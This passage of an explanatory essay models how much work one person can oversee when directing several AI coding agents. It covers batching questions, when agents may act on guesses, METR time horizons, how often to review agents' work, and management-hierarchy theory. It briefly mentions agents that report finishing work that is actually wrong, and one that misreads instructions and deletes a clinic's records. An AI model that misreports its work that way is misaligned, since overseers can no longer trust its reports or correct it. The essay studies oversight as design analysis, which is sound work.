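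Asynchronous work doesn't shorten a project whose steps depend on one another. Suppose each website repair takes twelve decisions, each depending on the result of the last. A person directing one agent finishes a repair in 7 working hours, or about 6 repairs in a 40-hour week. With seven agents, she finishes about 33 a week, but each one takes more than eight and a half hours. With fourteen, she finishes 40 a week, and each takes 14 hours. A clinic whose website is down would get it back soonest if she directed only one agent.

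Adding agents shortens a project only if it splits into parts that can run at the same time. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks for such parts before a developer starts any agents. In the paper's example, three agents do five coding tasks in two rounds, because two of the tasks have to wait for others. A fourth agent would save no time, since there would still be two rounds. The paper also cites a case study in which a developer with four agents finished projects in half the time it took to do one task after another. Splitting a project badly can make it take longer. One developer interviewed for the paper had let agents work on overlapping parts of the same program, and spent more time reconciling the results than doing the tasks in order would have taken.

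### How far the robot results carry over

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers and researchers at their own organisation in June 2026, all of whom regularly ran several coding agents at once. Eight of them usually ran three agents. The most each had run at once ranged from three to eight, except for one person who had given 20 small, separate problems to agents in the cloud. All 14 found that coordinating and watching the agents took effort, and they most consistently missed requests for help that were questions or errors.

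In August, Long and colleagues tested their tool on 16 other people, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel. Each person spent up to 20 minutes on each of two small programs, one with the tool and one without. The tool planned the work, kept a log of each agent, and showed on a dashboard which agents had finished or needed an answer.

| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
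| Most agents in use at once, on average | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me", out of 7 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| "I felt in control", out of 7 | 3.9 | 4.3 |

Throughput rose by 63%. The large improvement in noticing fits what Cummings and Mitchell found with aircraft, though the experiment can't separate the effect of the dashboard from that of the planning. The small rise in people's sense of control could easily be chance.

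The number of agents in use may have depended as much on the tasks as on the people. Each program had two tasks that changed the same file and two in which one needed the other's result. Only four of the six tasks could sensibly start at once, so nobody had much reason to run more than four agents. The same problem arose in Olsen and Wood's mazes, where people used fewer robots once little was left to search.

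Varied work makes the robot results less reliable. Crandall and Cummings (2007) assume identical robots on independent tasks, and say that mixed teams raise further issues. Someone who switches between identical robots in a maze already knows what each one can do, but the developer may go from a failed payment to a complaint about page layout, and has much more to recall each time. Her decisions will also vary more in length, and a very long one holds up every other agent. If she spends an hour on one hard question while the other six agents are running, about five of them will have stopped by the time she finishes.

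A bigger difference is that an agent's results are harder to judge than a robot's. Anyone can see whether a robot has touched its target, but an agent may report that it has finished when the work is wrong. An agent that still looks busy may also be going wrong. Olsen and Goodrich noticed a mild form of this in robots that were getting closer to their target while heading into a dead end. The tool in the 2026 experiment helped people see which agents had stopped, but several people said they looked less closely at the agents that were still running.

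A person can't read as fast as even one coding agent writes. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents that write 34 to 47 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, while an average adult reads about five. At those rates, an hour of one agent's output would take six to nine hours to read, so anyone directing more than one agent has to leave most of the output unread.

The experiment required no code review, so it can't show how many agents people could direct if they had to vouch for the results. Other research doesn't show this either. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, most studies of how people oversee AI are either conceptual or controlled tests of artificial checking tasks.

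The formulas still apply wherever agents stop and wait for a person, but the direction time has to include any checking the work needs. If the developer takes 20 minutes to read a repair properly, instead of 5 to glance at a summary and the test results, her fan-out drops from 7 to 2.5, and she can make at most 3 decisions an hour instead of 12.

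## What is gained and lost by batching decisions?

A person making a decision spends part of the time recalling what the project is and how far it has got. If they let several questions collect, they can do this once and then answer them all. Batching therefore shortens d, the direction time, and raises the limit of 1/d decisions per hour, but agents wait longer for answers.

### Sharing the cost of returning

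Suppose the developer spends much of the day on design work of her own, and her agents' questions about the clinics' websites take her away from it. She needs 6 minutes to get back into the context and 4 minutes to decide. If she answers each question as it comes, each takes 10 minutes and she makes 6 decisions an hour. If she answers six together, they take 6 + 6 × 4 = 30 minutes, a rate of 12 an hour. With r for the time it takes to get back into the context, a for the time each answer takes and n for the number of questions in the batch, the direction time is

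d = a + r/n

| Questions in the batch | Length of the session | Direction time per decision | Decisions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 min | 10 min | 6 |
| 2 | 14 min | 7 min | 8.6 |
| 3 | 18 min | 6 min | 10 |
| 6 | 30 min | 5 min | 12 |
| 12 | 54 min | 4.5 min | 13.3 |
| 24 | 102 min | 4.25 min | 14.1 |

As the batch grows, r/n approaches zero and each decision approaches 4 minutes, so no batch size can take her past 15 an hour.

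Batching saves less when the questions have little in common. Suppose she spends 2 of the 6 minutes leaving her own work and the other 4 recalling the website. Six questions about the same website still take half an hour, but six about different websites take 2 + 6 × 8 = 50 minutes. That is 7.2 questions an hour, hardly better than answering them one at a time. She would gain more if agents saved up their small questions about one website than if they sent her a longer list of unrelated ones.

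### How large should a batch be?

Factories face a similar choice. Setting up a machine to make a part costs the same however many parts it makes, so larger lots lower the setup cost per part but leave more parts in storage. In a February 1913 article in a magazine for factory managers, the engineer Ford Whitman Harris published a formula for the lot size that costs least. Erlenkotter (2013), in *Ford Whitman Harris's Economical Lot Size Model*, mentions a suggestion that Harris got the idea from Lord Kelvin's rule for choosing the thickness of electric cables, where a thicker cable costs more but wastes less power.

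For the developer, getting back into the context is the set-up, and the waiting questions are the stock. The rule needs four quantities, and the values here are for illustration:

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| r | Time to get back into the context | 0.1 hours |
| v | Skilled work that an hour of her attention could start | 9 hours |
| q | Questions that arrive per hour | 6 |
| c | Cost of keeping one question waiting for an hour, in skilled work | 0.3 hours |

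If she starts when n questions have collected, the first has waited (n − 1)/q hours and the last has not waited at all. The average wait is half of (n − 1)/q, so

cost per question = vr/n + c(n − 1)/(2q)

The first part falls as the batch grows, and the second part rises. Their sum is lowest where a slightly larger batch would add as much in waiting as it saves in attention, which happens when vr/n² = c/(2q). Solving for n gives the square-root rule:

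best batch size = √(2qrv/c)

Harris also started from the cost per item and, on Erlenkotter's reading, found the minimum with calculus. In the developer's case, the best batch is √(2 × 6 × 0.1 × 9 / 0.3) = √36, or six questions. In minutes of skilled work, each question then costs:

| Batch size | Getting back into the context | Waiting for the batch to fill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 0 | 54 |
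| 3 | 18 | 3 | 21 |
| 6 | 9 | 7.5 | 16.5 |
| 12 | 4.5 | 16.5 | 21 |
| 24 | 2.3 | 34.5 | 36.8 |

She doesn't have to get the size exactly right, since a batch half or twice the best size increases the total loss by only 27%. The table understates the loss from answering questions one at a time, because six an hour would fill her whole day and some would have to queue. Because of the square root, the best batch would only halve, to three, if each hour of waiting counted four times as much. But if clinics' websites were down and each hour of waiting counted as 10.8 hours of work, she should answer every question as soon as it arrives.

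The rule somewhat overstates the best batch size for agents. It leaves out the time that questions wait during the session while she answers others. Counting that time lowers the best batch size from six to about five. The rule also doesn't account for waiting agents asking no new questions. If she had seven agents that each ran for 30 minutes on average, six questions would take about 48 minutes to collect, compared with 26 at the starting rate.

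Batching delays a project most when its decisions depend on one another. In batches of six, a question waits 25 minutes on average for the batch to fill, so a repair that needs twelve decisions in sequence spends five hours waiting.

A better remedy is to shorten the time it takes to get back into the context. Suppose a few lines with each question, on where the project stands and what depends on the answer, cut that time from 6 minutes to 1.5. The best batch size would fall to three questions, the average wait to 10 minutes and the loss per question to 7.5 minutes of work, less than half of what it was. According to Erlenkotter, cheaper set-ups have likewise led factories to smaller lots and stocks.

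### Carrying on with a guess

While the batch fills, an agent can carry on working from its best guess at the answer, as the transport analyst's agent could have done with her rule. A wrong guess doesn't delay the project, because the agent would otherwise have spent that time waiting for the answer.

Let P be the chance that the guess is right, B the cost of the wait that a right guess avoids, and L the cost of discarding or undoing the work after a wrong one. Guessing pays when P × B is greater than (1 − P) × L, that is, when

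P > L/(B + L)

In the batches of six, the average wait costs 7.5 minutes of skilled work, so B is 7.5. Suppose the wasted machine time is worth one minute of skilled work. Each minute that the developer spends clearing up is worth nine:

| Her time to clear up a wrong guess | L | Guessing pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 min | 12% |
| 1 minute | 10 min | 57% |
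| 5 minutes | 46 min | 86% |

Her attention matters far more here than the machine's time, so an agent should do any work based on guesses in a separate copy of the website, which it can delete without involving her.

Guesses that build on one another quickly become risky. If each guess is right 80% of the time, work that depends on two of them can be kept 64% of the time, and work that depends on three can be kept 51% of the time. When a wrong guess takes the person directing the agent a minute to clear up, the agent should stop after the second guess and wait for direction.

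Good guesses also make larger batches worthwhile. If four guesses in five are right, only one question in five still delays the project by its waiting time, so c falls from 0.3 to 0.06 and the best batch grows from six to about thirteen. This assumes that a wrong guess is no harder to fix after two hours than after one, which is true if the agent is working on a copy it can delete, but not if its changes are scattered through a live website.

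Irreversible actions need a different rule. Suppose an agent wants to email 3,000 patients that their appointments have moved, and a mistaken email would do as much harm as losing 100 hours of skilled work. Waiting for an answer would lose seven and a half minutes of work, so by the formula the agent should send the email without one only if the chance of a mistake is below about 1 in 800. To be reasonably confident of an error rate that low, someone would have to see about 2,400 similar guesses with no mistakes, and no clinic sends that many such emails. The agent should therefore prepare the email and the list of recipients, then wait for an answer before sending.

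The developer should decide in advance which actions count as irreversible, because an agent that wrongly predicts her answer may also misjudge the harm. She can shorten the list by backing up data. If old appointment records are backed up, for example, the agent can delete them on a guess, because restoring them takes only a few minutes.

### How much does switching cost?

The 6-minute figure is an assumption, and studies of office work don't provide a firm number to replace it. The time people spend away from a task isn't a usable substitute, because someone who returns after 25 minutes may have spent that time on two other useful jobs.

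*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) found that people did interrupted work faster. In the experiment, 48 people, most of them German students, played a personnel manager and answered three sets of twelve emails. During two of the sets, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged about every two minutes with questions about personnel or unrelated matters, such as how many hot dogs to buy for the company party. Excluding the time spent on interruptions, the emails took 22.8 minutes without interruptions and 20.3 to 20.6 minutes with them. When interrupted, people made no more errors but wrote slightly less. They rated their stress at 6.9 on a 20-point scale without interruptions and above 9 with them.

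Mark and colleagues suggest that people hurried to make up for the time they expected to lose, which could have hidden time lost in getting back to the emails. The emails also needed little context, because a fact sheet held most of the answers. Someone who has to judge a change to a clinic's payment system has much more to recall. Interruptions on the same topic were as disruptive as those on a different one. This is some evidence against sorting questions by website, but it also comes from very simple work.

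Switching can also harm the next task. Leroy (2009), in *Why is it so hard to do my work?*, argued that people have to stop thinking about one task before they can do well on another. Jarrett (2009), in *The surprising benefits of time pressure at work*, describes Leroy's two experiments. In the first, 84 undergraduates did a word task that was impossible for some of them to finish, and half worked under time pressure. They then had to pick out real words from strings of letters. Those who recognised words from the earlier task unusually quickly were probably still thinking about it. Students who had finished the task under time pressure showed the least sign of this. In the second experiment, with 78 undergraduates, those who had finished the first task under time pressure did best at judging CVs afterwards. Finishing without time pressure did not have the same benefit.

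If this carries over to directing agents, the developer should settle each question before starting the next, and a fixed end to the session may help her. Neither experiment closely resembles her work, though the task with CVs is more similar than the word puzzles.

Leroy and Theresa Glomb later tested a remedy in *Task interrupted* (University of Washington, 2018). Before switching, people took about a minute to write down where they had stopped and what remained to do. In laboratory studies of 66 and 44 students, those who wrote such a plan made better decisions about job applicants and remembered more from the applicants' résumés. This suggests that the developer might give her agents better answers if she first wrote a note about her design work. Leroy expects that the plan would also help people when they return to the first task, but the studies did not examine this, so they don't show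 that the developer would get back to her design any faster.

Trials of batched email come closer to what she would be doing. In *Checking email less frequently reduces stress*, Kushlev and Dunn (2015) asked 124 adults to limit themselves to three checks a day for one week and to check as often as they could in another, in random order. They actually checked about 5 times a day in the limited week and 13 in the other, and answered nearly as many messages in the limited week. Average daily stress, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 1.46 in the limited week and 1.55 in the other. Their ratings of their own productivity hardly differed. Kushlev and Dunn warn that they tested many outcomes, so the result for stress could be chance, and that they recruited people with some freedom over when to read email.

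A Dutch financial firm tried the same limit for a month with whole teams, assigned by location rather than at random. Wijngaards, Pronk and Burger (2022), in *For whom and under what circumstances does email message batching work?*, found fewer interruptions in the teams that batched. Those teams also felt less exhausted at the end of the month, especially people who got a lot of email or thought nobody expected an instant reply, but the benefit had gone two weeks later. Only 53 of the 112 employees chosen completed the survey at the end, and those who got a lot of email were more likely to drop out.

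Two smaller studies give mixed evidence. Gloria Mark and Stephen Voida cut office workers off from email and found that people switched windows twice as often with email as without it, according to UC Irvine. But the study compared email with no email at all, and Kushlev and Dunn report that it had 13 participants. Mark, Iqbal and colleagues (2016) logged 40 office workers for 12 days in *Email Duration, Batching and Self-interruption*. Wijngaards and colleagues report that this study found no significant link between batching and stress.

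The two trials of batched email measured how people felt. They did not measure how many good decisions people made per hour or how much the delay hurt those waiting for a reply, and the square-root rule is a trade-off between these two things. None of these studies involved directing AI agents.

In *The Orchestration Tax is You*, the developer Addy Osmani (2026) describes running several coding agents at once. He finds that five agents mean "5 cold reloads" of context, plus a constant worry about which one to check next. He says that he has never felt more productive with his tools, or more tired. He advises letting work pile up a little and reviewing four agents in one sitting, which he finds much easier than checking one, doing something else and coming back cold. He also advises running only as many agents as one can review properly, which he puts in the low single digits for most people.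 His account supports the idea that returning to a task takes extra time and effort, but he gives no timings, so it doesn't show how much.

Osmani keeps hard problems out of this routine. He lets agents work on self-contained tasks in the background, but handles strange bugs and design questions one at a time, with nothing else running if necessary. This makes sense because batching saves a smaller share of the time on hard problems. A small question takes 10 minutes, 6 of which are spent getting back into the context, so batching can save more than half of the time. A question that needs an hour's thought takes 66 minutes with the same 6 minutes included, so batching could save at most 9%, and the other agents in the batch would wait an extra hour for their answers.

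## How far do longer delegated tasks raise the limit?

The limit of w/d also rises if each decision starts more work. If the developer gave the agent four of the booking page's sixteen stages at a time, she would make four decisions instead of sixteen, and each would start more than nine hours of work instead of about two. At 15 minutes per decision, direction would take one hour instead of four, and the limit would rise from 10 to 40.

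This works only if the agent makes the other twelve decisions well enough by itself and she can judge nine hours of work about as quickly as two hours. There is far more evidence about the first condition than the second.

### How METR measures the length of a task

METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. One task, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick out a shell script from four file names. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and an eight-hour task is to write a much faster version of a tool that simulates trades.

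Skilled professionals did most of the tasks, and Kwa and colleagues recorded how long the successful attempts took. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. Models fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so Kwa and colleagues fitted a falling curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half. The 80% horizons were a sixth to a quarter as long as the 50% horizons.

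A time horizon measures how long a task would take a person, not how long an agent runs, as *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out. Anthropic reports that Claude took about two hours to find out why tens of thousands of training jobs were crashing, which would normally have taken two to three days. The work per decision, w, was therefore two to three days, but the running time, which determines how many other agents a person could direct meanwhile, was about two hours.

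The people METR timed were also skilled but new to each problem. When Kwa and colleagues compared times for some changes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the AI's results matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A task that takes a newcomer 16 hours might therefore take a developer one to three hours on a program she knows well, and w would be smaller for her by the same factor.

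### What the horizons were in 2026

METR estimated in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a 50% horizon of "at least" 16 hours. Anthropic's essay describes this as how long the model "could work", which readers could mistake for running time. The 80% horizon was about three hours, though the writer Ramez Naam gives four hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. In June METR published three incompatible estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider them robust.

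Part of the problem is that there are few long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. METR (2026) noted in March that none took over 30 hours, and that the choice of tasks was probably the largest source of uncertainty in the results. The time a task takes people is also an imperfect guide to how difficult it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) finds that this measure works well overall, but with a notable kink between 2 and 30 minutes.

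The trend is clearer than any one model's score. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's January figures give a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, and Anthropic's essay gives roughly four months.

METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

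Results on companies' own work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports the share of research tasks that agents completed without human intervention. Between March and October 2026, this share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. From such data, Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting in the agents' favour for unclear tasks and faulty tools. His figure for Google is nine minutes.

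Naam says that benchmark forecasts overstate these horizons 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. But the forecasts he uses are extrapolated from a general index of AI capability rather than based on tasks METR has tested. He also accepts that an expert in the field might need only a tenth of the time METR records. Adjusting for that would leave a three- to fourfold gap, which could easily come from messier work. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, though their performance on both kinds improved at a similar rate.

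### Accepted work per hour of attention

A longer assignment is more likely to fail, and the developer spends time reviewing it whether or not it succeeds. If failed work is worth nothing and she always recognises it, then

accepted work per hour of attention = chance of success × length of task / direction time

Suppose she gives an agent with Mythos Preview's horizons a three-hour task. It succeeds 80% of the time, so she gets 2.4 hours of accepted work on average. If directing and reviewing the task takes her 10 minutes, that is about 14 hours of accepted work per hour of attention. A 16-hour task succeeds half the time, so it yields 8 hours of accepted work on average. If it takes an hour to review, she gets only 8 hours per hour of attention. Both review times are assumptions, since METR's horizons don't measure how long a person would need to check the results. The longer task is better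 only if she can review it in less than 33 minutes.

The same calculation can be applied to the improvement at OpenAI, assuming typical lengths of three and six hours for its two groups of tasks and, again, 10 minutes of review for the shorter task. In March, the six-hour task was the better choice only if its review took less than about 11 minutes. By October, its review could take up to 15 minutes. Longer tasks have become more attractive there, but shorter ones are still better if reviewing twice the work takes twice as long. The calculation counts a task as worthless if anyone had to step in, so it understates the value of both lengths.

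A high success rate helps little if the tasks have to be very short. If each review takes 10 minutes, Naam's 16-minute task with 80% success yields 1.3 hours of accepted work per hour of the developer's attention, so she might almost as well do it herself. A three-hour task that succeeds 46% of the time yields more than 8 hours, even though she rejects most of what she reviews.

### How often should a person look?

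The developer can check a long assignment partway through and, if she finds an error, send the agent back to the last point she approved. Checking more often takes more of her attention but reduces the amount of work each error spoils.

Suppose the agent works at her speed, so that it does an hour of skilled work in each hour it runs. She reviews the work every T hours, and each review takes r hours. An hour of her time costs as much as k hours of the agent's. The agent makes an error every M hours on average. Each error stays hidden until the next review and spoils all the work done since the previous one.

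Each review costs rk agent hours, which is rk/T for every hour of work. If T is much shorter than M, the chance of an error between two reviews is about T/M. An error wastes T hours, so the average loss is T²/M per interval, or T/M for every hour of work. Then

cost per hour of work = rk/T + T/M

As with batch size, the best choice balances the falling part against the rising one. Here that means rk/T = T/M, so

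best interval = √(rkM)

If a review takes 15 minutes, her time costs four times as much as the agent's and errors come every 100 hours, the best interval is √(0.25 × 4 × 100), or 10 hours. Reviews then add about 10% to the cost of the work, and redoing spoiled work adds another 10%. (An exact calculation, which allows for errors in the repeated work too, gives 9.5 hours.)

With an agent that is four times as reliable, M is 400 and the best interval is 20 hours, only twice as long. Each hour of her attention then covers 80 hours of the agent's work instead of 40. If time horizons double every four months and reliability grows in proportion, reliability grows eightfold in a year, but by this rule each hour of attention would cover only about 2.8 times as much work.

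She gains so little because a longer interval puts more of the agent's work at risk. If the agent's time were nearly free, she wouldn't mind losing it, and the best interval would approach M and grow almost in proportion to reliability. The square-root formula wouldn't hold in that case, since it requires an interval far below M. But agents can be expensive. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives OpenAI's estimate that its median researcher was spending $2,400 a day on coding agents in October.

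Computer engineers face the same choice when a calculation runs for days on a machine that may crash. They save its state at intervals, so a crash loses only the work since the last save. In 1974 John Young published a square-root rule for how often to save, which John Daly refined in 2006. Young's rule has an extra 2 under the square root, because engineers notice a crash at once and lose only half an interval of work on average. Later work on silent errors, which corrupt a calculation without stopping it, gives the rule without the 2. If the developer could keep everything the agent did before its mistake, she would also lose only half an interval on average, and should look every 14 hours.

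All of this assumes that errors are equally likely at any time during a task. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines whether METR's results fit a constant rate of failure. At a constant rate, the 80% horizon would be about 32% of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 17 to 25%, and Mythos Preview's figures give about 19%, so agents fail on short tasks more often than a constant rate would predict. The agent may be unable to do some of those tasks at all, or it may misread the instructions. An early review would catch such failures, and later reviews could be further apart. But METR's figures compare different tasks, so they don't show when errors happen within a long task.

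The tested agents also make errors more often than once every 100 hours. At a constant failure rate, one error every 100 hours would mean a 50% horizon of 69 hours. A 50% horizon of 16 hours means an error every 23 hours, so the developer should look about every four hours. The rule also depends on how often agents fail at tasks they usually get right, which is hard to measure. Kwa and colleagues could not confidently estimate horizons at a 95% success rate. The rule also accounts only for wasted work, not for any harm the agent does before the developer looks.

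### When review grows with the work

The calculations so far use a review time of 15 minutes, however much work the review covers. But review time may grow with the amount of output, as it does in Liang's model. The table shows accepted work per hour of attention under three assumptions about review time, all of which set it at 10 minutes for a three-hour task. The success rates for one-hour and eight-hour tasks come from a curve of the type METR uses, drawn through 80% at three hours and 50% at sixteen.

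| Length of task | Chance of success | Review always takes 10 min | Review takes 5 min, plus 1 min 40 s per hour of work | Review takes 3 min 20 s per hour of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 91% | 5.5 | 8.2 | 16.4 |
| 3 hours | 80% | 14.4 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| 8 hours | 64% | 30.7 | 16.8 | 11.5 |
| 16 hours | 50% | 48.0 | 15.2 | 9.0 |

If review always takes 10 minutes, the developer gets the most accepted work per hour of attention by handing over the longest task in the table. The shortest task is best if review time grows in proportion to the work, because longer tasks fail more often and save no review time per hour of work. In that case, even an agent that never failed would give her 18 hours of accepted work per hour of attention, whatever the task's length. She would need more than nine hours to review a month-long task, which METR counts as 167 working hours.

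The middle case seems closest to ordinary work, where she spends some of the time getting back into the context and the rest reading. Longer tasks then spread the fixed five minutes over more work. Extending them from three hours to eight raises her output by about a sixth, but extending them to sixteen loses more than half of that gain. With a perfect agent, her output could approach 36 hours of work per hour of attention but not exceed it.

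### Checks that take no human time

Tests can keep review time from growing with the amount of work. A test is a program that runs the agent's code and compares the result with the expected one. A longer program may take the computer longer to test, but the person still reads only a list of passes and failures.

Anthropic uses such a check when it asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The code must still pass the same correctness checks, and Anthropic measures how much faster it runs. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. If the checks are good enough, nobody has to follow the model's reasoning to know that it succeeded.

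A formal proof can give a stronger guarantee. The agent writes a proof that a computer can check step by step, and the developer reads only the statement it proves, such as that two patients can never book the same appointment. The proof might be thousands of lines long without adding to her work. But she still has to judge whether that statement is the one that matters, and she could not have learned from a proof about double bookings that patients wanted to cancel appointments.

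In the earlier example, the 16-hour task yielded 8 hours of accepted work per hour of attention because half of the attempts she read had failed. If tests rejected every failed attempt and the agent tried again, she would get 16 hours. If the test results also let her cut her review from an hour to 15 minutes, she would get 64. Tests that caught only a third of the failures would raise the yield from 8 hours to just 9.6.

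Some kinds of automatic checking may realistically catch a third of errors. Anthropic found that having Claude review every code change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Those bugs had already got past skilled engineers, so the tool might catch a larger share of ordinary mistakes. Under the rule for how often to look, the best interval between checks rises from 10 hours to about 12 if automatic checking catches a third of errors, and to about 32 if it catches nine in ten.

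METR's time horizons come from work that is unusually easy to check, because Kwa and colleagues used only tasks that a computer could score. Nathan Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that these tasks leave out much of what makes real work hard, including value judgments, and that very few of them penalize mistakes. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify and companies can therefore train models automatically. It warns that progress on other work may not have accelerated as much. So horizons probably grow fastest on tasks that already take little effort to review.

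Agents' success can vary widely between tasks, even within one company. According to OpenAI figures reported by TechRadar, agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of those that involved writing software to run finished models. Work that looked complete could still contain mistakes that needed a lot of human correction.

In one of METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. The accepted work per hour of human attention was therefore zero, however long a person would have needed to produce the designs.

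Writing tests also takes attention. If the developer spends two hours writing tests that save her 45 minutes per review, she will have saved more time than she spent by the third review. The tests are well worth writing for forty clinics' booking pages, but not for an experiment she will run once.

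## What do managers' spans of control and layered organisations teach?

Firms reached the limit on one person's attention long before AI agents existed, and dealt with it by putting managers between the owner and the workers. A manager's span of control is the number of people who report directly to them. If every manager has a span of seven, there are seven people in the first layer below the top, 49 in the second and 343 in the third.

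Managers exist only because the owner's time is limited. Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, points out that in standard economic theory an owner who could take in any amount of information would not need them, because every worker could report to the owner and wait for instructions. Economists who assume the owner's time is limited disagree about how much the owner loses by directing workers through managers.

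### Instructions that fade

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that some of the owner's intentions are lost at every layer. He defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. If that fraction is 90% at each of three layers, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, of the owner's intentions survive. The 343 workers then do as much of what the owner wants as 250 who understood it perfectly.

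Williamson took the idea from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass a story or drawing along a chain. After eighteen people had each copied the previous person's sketch, a drawing of an owl had become recognisably a cat. The people in such chains were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes Williamson's further point that an owner who is already fully occupied can't add the new layer's reports to the old ones. To cover more, the owner has to give up detail. Both the distortion and the loss of detail occur even if every subordinate wants exactly what the owner wants.

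Growth stops paying when the fading outweighs the extra hands. Suppose each worker would produce twice their wage if they followed the owner's intentions perfectly, and pay rises by half at each step up the hierarchy, including the owner's own. With a span of seven and 90% control per layer, Williamson's model gives these results:

| Layers below the owner | Workers at the bottom | Share of intentions that survives | Profit, in workers' wages |
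|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 90% | 4 |
| 2 | 49 | 81% | 18 |
| 3 | 343 | 73% | 64 |
| 4 | 2,401 | 66% | 96 |
| 5 | 16,807 | 59% | −1,540 |

In the model, the owner should stop at four layers. If agents did the same work at a tenth of the wage, adding a fifth layer would be highly profitable, even though 41% of the work would then miss its purpose. The model assumes misdirected work is useless but harmless, whereas an agent that misunderstands its instructions may cause damage, such as deleting a clinic's records.

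An owner can avoid a layer by widening spans of control. Two layers with spans of about 19 reach about as many workers as three layers with spans of seven. But managers with more subordinates have less time for each, so control per layer probably falls. The wider spans are better as long as control per layer stays above about 85%.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn think the decline can also reinforce itself. In their simulation, a boss with slightly wrong information asks slightly wrong questions and gets worse information back. Control collapsed suddenly in eight of ten runs, each of 100 rounds of decisions, and they conclude that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable. However, an earlier version of the simulation produced no collapse until they added the assumption that distortion grows more than proportionally as the boss's information gets worse. Their conclusion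 therefore depends on that assumption, though the feedback loop is plausible for someone who knows her agents' work only from summaries.

How well instructions survive being passed down a hierarchy depends on what they are about. *Transmission control through organizational hierarchy* used 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments to compare two kinds of control. Output control, where managers judge people by results, passed through three levels with relatively little loss. Behaviour control, where managers supervise how people work, showed almost no consistency from one level to the next. The study attributes this to local conditions, so some of the inconsistency may be sensible adaptation. A firm can therefore expect "every booking must go through" to survive several layers better than "be considerate to anxious patients".

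Unlike Bartlett's volunteers, AI agents at every layer can receive the owner's original words. This removes copying errors as instructions pass down, but the agents can still misread them. A person or software still has to shorten the reports sent back up, since the owner couldn't read them all.

### Checks that nobody expects

Williamson took the loss at each layer as given. Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, asked where it comes from and found that it depends on how managers supervise. In their model, everyone, including supervisors, would rather not work. A supervisor divides their time equally among subordinates, and anyone found idle loses pay for the idle time.

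If workers know when someone is watching, they work only then. Getting ten people to work half the week each takes five person-weeks of watching. The supervisors also work only while someone watches them, so the owner would have to do five weeks of watching every week. Adding layers of supervisors therefore doesn't help, and the owner's time limits the size of the firm.

If the checks come unannounced, the firm can grow without limit. A supervisor who might look at any of ten workers at any moment can keep all ten working, at least for part of the week, and the owner can check the supervisors the same way. When a worker becomes a supervisor, the firm loses what that worker produced and gains the profit from a new group. If it was worthwhile for the owner to give up production work to supervise the first group, the same exchange is worthwhile at every later layer.

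Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this result as dependent on "brave additional assumptions", while Mookherjee reports that it survives several more realistic versions of the model. They disagree partly because they consider different kinds of loss. Unannounced checks on hours deal with idleness, but they would not detect a worker who has misunderstood the job and is working hard on the wrong thing. Mookherjee also describes a model by Yingyi Qian in which output depends directly on the effort of every manager in the chain, and nobody can be made to work the whole time. The losses then multiply, and the limit on size returns.

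A developer directing agents can use unannounced checks to learn how often their work is wrong. In this model, the checks also make workers put in more effort because they might lose pay, but agents have no pay to lose. Checks improve the agents' later work only if someone uses the results to correct or retrain them.

### Passing up the exceptions

Both theories concern how well subordinates carry out orders. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, instead asks who should know what. His answer is a form of management by exception, in which workers solve common problems themselves and pass only the ones they can't solve up to managers.

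Each worker meets one problem per period. Some problems are common and others rare, and learning to solve any of them takes time and money. It is worth teaching workers the common ones. A rare problem might come up once a year for each worker, so it is cheaper to teach its solution to one specialist who serves them all. Workers who are stuck don't know who has the answer, and finding out would take effort, so they ask the layer above. If that layer doesn't know either, the question goes to the next layer up.

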